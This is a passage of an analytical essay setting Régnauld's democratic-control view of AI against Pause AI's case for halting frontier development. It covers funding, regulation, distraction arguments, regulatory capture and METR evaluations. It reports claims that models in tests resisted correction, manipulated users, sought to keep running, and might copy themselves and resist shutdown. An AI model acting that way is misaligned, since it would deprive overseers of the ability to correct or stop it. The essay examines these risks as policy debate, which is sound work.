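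Régnauld would start with what the computing is for, before the questions an "ethical" debate would cover: cooling water, waste heat and the privacy of patient records. The city would study local needs and present the case to a citizens' conference, which might reduce the project after concluding that the region needs 30 megawatts and can do without the other 70. Participants would then decide how to use the remaining capacity, for example by giving hospitals priority and ruling out contracts for police facial recognition. Nurses' unions would have a say over which AI tools the hospital ran on the machines, and patients could still book appointments by telephone. A public company with users and staff on its board would own the site.

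The first problem is funding. At roughly ten million euros per megawatt, excluding chips, the smaller centre costs about 300 million euros, and the investor who would have paid for the large one has left. If he builds it in the next region or in Spain, the city will have spared its own river and power lines, but total consumption will hardly have changed. This is a reason for rules at national or European level as well.

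### Models built abroad

Democratic control is harder when the developer is American, as in the example. Régnauld writes that data centres in France mostly host AI systems imported from the United States, and he asks how the left should deal with its technological dependence on "empires". His guiding idea concerns design, but engineers in California make most of the design decisions long before a French union or town council sees the product. His four means can affect where and how people in France use a foreign model, but they give no one there a say in what its developer trains next.

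There are partial remedies. A public data centre could run open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained files, and engineers could adapt them to purposes citizens had chosen, though they would still start from someone else's design. The European Union can do more, because it can set conditions for selling models in a market that American companies do not want to lose. Vance's attack in Paris on European rules suggests that the rules do burden those companies.

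Even this leverage works best against harms that arise where people use a system, such as surveillance or degraded work. A town that refuses a chatbot protects its own staff and residents from it, but remains as exposed as everyone else to a system that escapes its developer's control on another continent.

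## The case for existential-risk work and a pause, and where the sides part

No campaigner for a pause appears to have replied to Régnauld by name. The closest thing to an exchange is Gresea Échos' *Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle* (2026), an issue of a Belgian quarterly on economic alternatives that came out some months before his book. It contains interviews with Maxime Fournes, the president of Pause AI, and with Le Mouton Numérique, the association Régnauld co-founded. (The association answered as a collective and stressed that its members hold a wide range of opinions, so its answers are not necessarily his.)

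### The case for a pause

Fournes is a former researcher in deep learning, the technique behind today's models. In December 2025 he became president of Pause AI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023. He argues that because engineers train a neural network on data instead of writing its rules, they don't know exactly what it has learned or how it will behave in a new situation. He says dozens of tests have already shown models resisting correction, manipulating users or trying to keep themselves running. A model that matched people at every kind of intellectual work would also run day and night, perhaps fifty times faster than a person, in as many copies as its owner could pay for. He expects companies and governments to delegate more and more decisions to such systems until people make none.

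Nobody could then correct the mistake. Flying became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and engineers changed the next aircraft, but that method requires another chance after a failure. This matters for Régnauld in particular, because nobody could use his right to undo digitisation on a system that has copied itself elsewhere and resists attempts to switch it off.

Pause IA's *La faisabilité d'une pause*, an undated text from the French side of the movement, makes another argument that Régnauld might find hard to reject. Governments struggle to regulate products that millions of people already use. The AI that Pause IA fears is not yet part of daily life, and only a few laboratories are building it, so it is easier to act now than later. If chatbots are as entrenched as Régnauld thinks, that is a reason to stop the next generation before it becomes entrenched too.

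How likely is the catastrophe? Fournes puts the average estimate of extinction among AI safety researchers at about 30 per cent. He names no survey, and people who choose that field are likely to be more worried than most. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite an older survey of machine-learning researchers whose median respondent gave 5 per cent to outcomes such as extinction. Fournes replies that even a tenth of his own figure would justify an unprecedented effort. Counting only people alive today, that gives

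0.03 × 8 billion people = 240 million deaths, in expectation.

How many of those deaths a pause would prevent depends on whether it works. But the sum includes no unborn people, so the objections to Bostrom's arithmetic don't affect it.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a defence of longtermists and effective altruists, Brennan concludes that they disagree with their critics mainly about facts. Whatever they think about the far future, people who believe that AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about AI, while those who don't will worry more about the climate. Brennan is right if the probability is a few per cent. At one in a million, the sum above comes to only 8,000 deaths, so the argument would also have to count future generations. Brennan also points out that Émile Torres, one of longtermism's fiercest critics, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

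Fournes asks for four rules: developers would need permission to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, independent experts would test it before release, it would have to meet the risk standards of aviation and nuclear power, and regulators could withdraw a dangerous model quickly. Several of these rules would also help with present-day harms. A tester who checks whether a model can hack a hospital can also check whether it discriminates between patients. Fournes also wants older systems, such as scoring and recommendation algorithms, to be public and open to audit, which is close to what Le Mouton Numérique has demanded of the French benefits agency.

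The overlap is smaller for surveillance, since police facial recognition needs no advanced model. Fournes supports the European AI Act but complains that it sorts systems by use and not by capability, which he compares to regulating cars by their colour. This is a little unfair, because the act also requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to assess risks and report incidents, although they don't have to ask permission first.

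During the pause, Fournes would hold a citizens' convention, a public consultation and a parliamentary debate on what kind of AI people want. These proposals are in line with Régnauld's own views. It is less certain that existing institutions could use the time well. Hugues Bersini of FARI, a Brussels institute for AI in the public interest, shares the fear of losing control and would love to see citizens design public algorithms. But he told Gresea Échos that none of the participatory experiments he has read about has yet produced one.

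Pause IA would enforce a halt by having governments track specialised chips, much as they track materials for nuclear weapons. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and Nvidia designs the best ones for AI. Pause IA suggests that a halt in the United States, or even in California alone, could be enough at first because China is far behind. That assessment is out of date, as Chinese laboratories now trail by months. Fournes himself thinks a pause would require an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

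### Does talk of extinction distract from present-day harms?

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday and attend to today's risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, mentions that the question of extinction had by then reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Politicians were paying attention to it, but that doesn't prove it distracted them from anything else.

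*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the distraction claim into three steps. A critic has to identify a real development, such as hype or company bosses' influence over policy, then show that talk of extinction caused it, and finally show that it keeps people from dealing with present-day harms. The argument from hype fails at the second step, because the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. The argument from bosses' influence is stronger, because an executive who resists regulation while offering to regulate himself may well divert attention from the damage his products do.

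Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether headlines about catastrophic AI risk distract ordinary readers from AI's immediate harms. They recruited 10,800 people, 9,300 of them in the United States and the rest in Britain, for three online experiments between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

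The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on opinions about immediate harms, compared with the control group, was as follows:

| What participants rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of those harms within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
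| Impact of those harms if they occur (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the February result stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In that result concern rose, which points away from distraction. The drop of 0.42 in May points towards distraction, but it narrowly missed significance and disappeared when they asked again in June with a larger sample. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

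This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but it can't show what years of such coverage do. Participants could also give every danger a high score, whereas a parliament has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats funding, expertise and the priorities of regulators as open questions. It also contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. In at least one case, legislators have addressed both kinds of danger. The EU's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on a month after the British government's 2023 summit on AI safety, bans social scoring and regulates the most powerful models.

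Le Mouton Numérique admits that technocritics can cause distraction too. It has campaigned against the algorithm that France's family benefits agency uses to decide which claimants to investigate. It fears that if the campaigners win in court, journalists will lose interest in the claimants, and officials will go on investigating them just as unfairly without software. By the same reasoning, a critic of facial recognition could distract people from police powers.

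At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, France's leading AI company, told *Le Monde* and the radio station France Inter that his American rivals' warnings were mostly "distraction tactics". The real danger, he said, was that a few companies would gain influence over what people think, including at elections. A technocritic could agree, but Mensch sells the same kind of product, and his alternative is more of it from Mistral. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying in September that his company would not slow down. Neither Mensch's commercial interest nor Amodei's makes their claims false, but both can be accused of telling a convenient story.

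### Who would gain power

According to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), Mensch also called his rivals' warnings "marketing of fear" in June and described their demand for regulation as a way to stop others catching up. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the same charge against Dario Amodei of Anthropic in November, calling his proposals "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules that should restrain them.

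In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, inspectors inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The charge of capture is partly right, because a company as rich as Anthropic can pay for assessments and inspectors more easily than a newcomer can. But a ceiling on capability, unlike a licence, stops the leaders first and lets everyone else catch up, which would benefit Mistral. The charge therefore applies more to Amodei's plan than to the pause he rejects. Campaigners are aware of the danger, and Pause IA warns that companies involved in regulation might get a pause lifted too early.

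If alarm were simply good for business, more companies would have spread it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about artificial general intelligence, and Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed a California safety bill in 2024. Fournes adds that independent researchers developed the argument that AI poses an existential risk long before these companies took it up. His claim that OpenAI and Anthropic have largely stopped talking about extreme risks is less convincing, because Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a long essay on them in January 2026, and a month later Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international agency like the one for atomic energy.

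The pressure to slow down also comes from people who work for AI companies but don't run them. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of these employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They are not disinterested, since they draw salaries and often hold shares, but a slowdown could cost them money. Because they design the technology, they are better placed than any French union or town council to demand the control over design that Régnauld wants. However, they asked their government to act and did not claim a vote for themselves.

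On 12 November, the consumer-rights group Public Citizen and other non-profits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI division of SpaceX. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. Their evidence includes statements by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity, so warnings that supposedly serve the companies are also being used against them.

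Specialists don't seem to regard concentrated power and dangerous machines as rival worries either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, which questions a panel of experts in successive rounds. The 272 experts each picked the three AI risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 per cent, while 23.5 per cent included the centralisation of power and 21.6 per cent included dangerous capabilities. With 24 risks on the list, random choices would have given each about 12.5 per cent. Experts therefore picked all three more often than chance would predict, but were far from a consensus on any of them.

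### How serious the danger is now

In October 2026, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers never intended). METR's best guess was that the claim had been correct in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic had trained or guarded them well. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

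If the risk is low because AI capability is limited, it stays low only while those limits last. In November METR reported that the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best models could complete tasks of about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on some new, harder tasks.

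Fournes uses this kind of growth to answer the distraction claim. Officials take about six months to analyse a risk and another year or two to regulate it, he argues, so they are always dealing with the models of a few years ago. He assumed a doubling every four to seven months. At METR's faster rate, a delay of two years means

24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings, and 2^6.7 ≈ 100.

The law would take effect when models could handle tasks a hundred times longer than those its drafters had in mind. The trend may not hold for two years, and models that can do longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous. Still, a government that waits for clear harm before it starts drafting a law will be late.

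Growing capability does not show whether a very capable system would serve its owners, as Régnauld's account implies, or escape their control, and the evidence on that question is weaker. Researchers often design tests to provoke bad behaviour, and a model that resists correction in a contrived setting might not do so in ordinary use. Some of Fournes's examples also fit Régnauld's account better than his own. In one, a largely automated attack, Chinese hackers used Anthropic's Claude against about thirty organisations. The model did what its users wanted, so this was misuse rather than a loss of control. METR's doubts about Anthropic's report support Fournes's side, because they mean that nobody has shown the models to be safe.

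### Whether a pause leaves ownership alone

In La Fabrique's extract, Régnauld describes critics who see a halt as the only solution and don't question the capitalism behind AI. The first part of this description does not fit Pause AI, since Fournes says a pause is a means of regaining control, not an end in itself. He sets two conditions for resuming work on general intelligence. Researchers must be able to demonstrate that a system pursues the aims people have given it, and societies must have decided who controls such systems, how to share wealth when human labour is no longer necessary, and how to prevent an unprecedented concentration of power. He wants societies to decide these questions before anyone builds the technology, because afterwards the balance of power will already be fixed.

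The second half fits much better. The interviewer for Gresea Échos asked Fournes why he didn't campaign instead for open models, public ownership of infrastructure and workers' control over deployment. He accepted control over deployment and explained why he would not put dangerous models in everyone's hands, but he did not say who should own the data centres. Fournes objects to decisions by a handful of companies driven by profit and competition, but his remedies are permits, tests and a treaty. His movement, Pause IA, even considers it fortunate for enforcement that so few companies control the supply of chips, and breaking up those companies would make a pause harder to police.

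The longer a pause lasted, the more it would hurt the owners. They could wait out six months, but Fournes's conditions might take decades to satisfy. Investors have paid for data centres partly because they expect much stronger models, so an open-ended halt could wipe out much of the value of those investments even without nationalisation.

Le Mouton Numérique would probably not be satisfied with that. It argues that as long as present power structures last, new technical systems will appear to maintain them. This is persuasive about the benefits agency, where officials could carry out the same investigations by hand, but less so about a system that nobody can control, which would be dangerous whoever owned it. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl was state-owned. A public AI company with unions and users on its board could make a comparable mistake, especially if its government feared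 falling behind another country.

Régnauld's programme would therefore need something like Fournes's first condition, and somebody with the authority to forbid a training run even when workers and citizens wanted the run to go ahead. Such an authority could also do some of what Régnauld wants, because a government that can refuse permission to train a model can also grant it on terms, such as a public stake in the data centre or a veto for the staff. Fournes does not ask for this, but his version of a pause does not rule it out.
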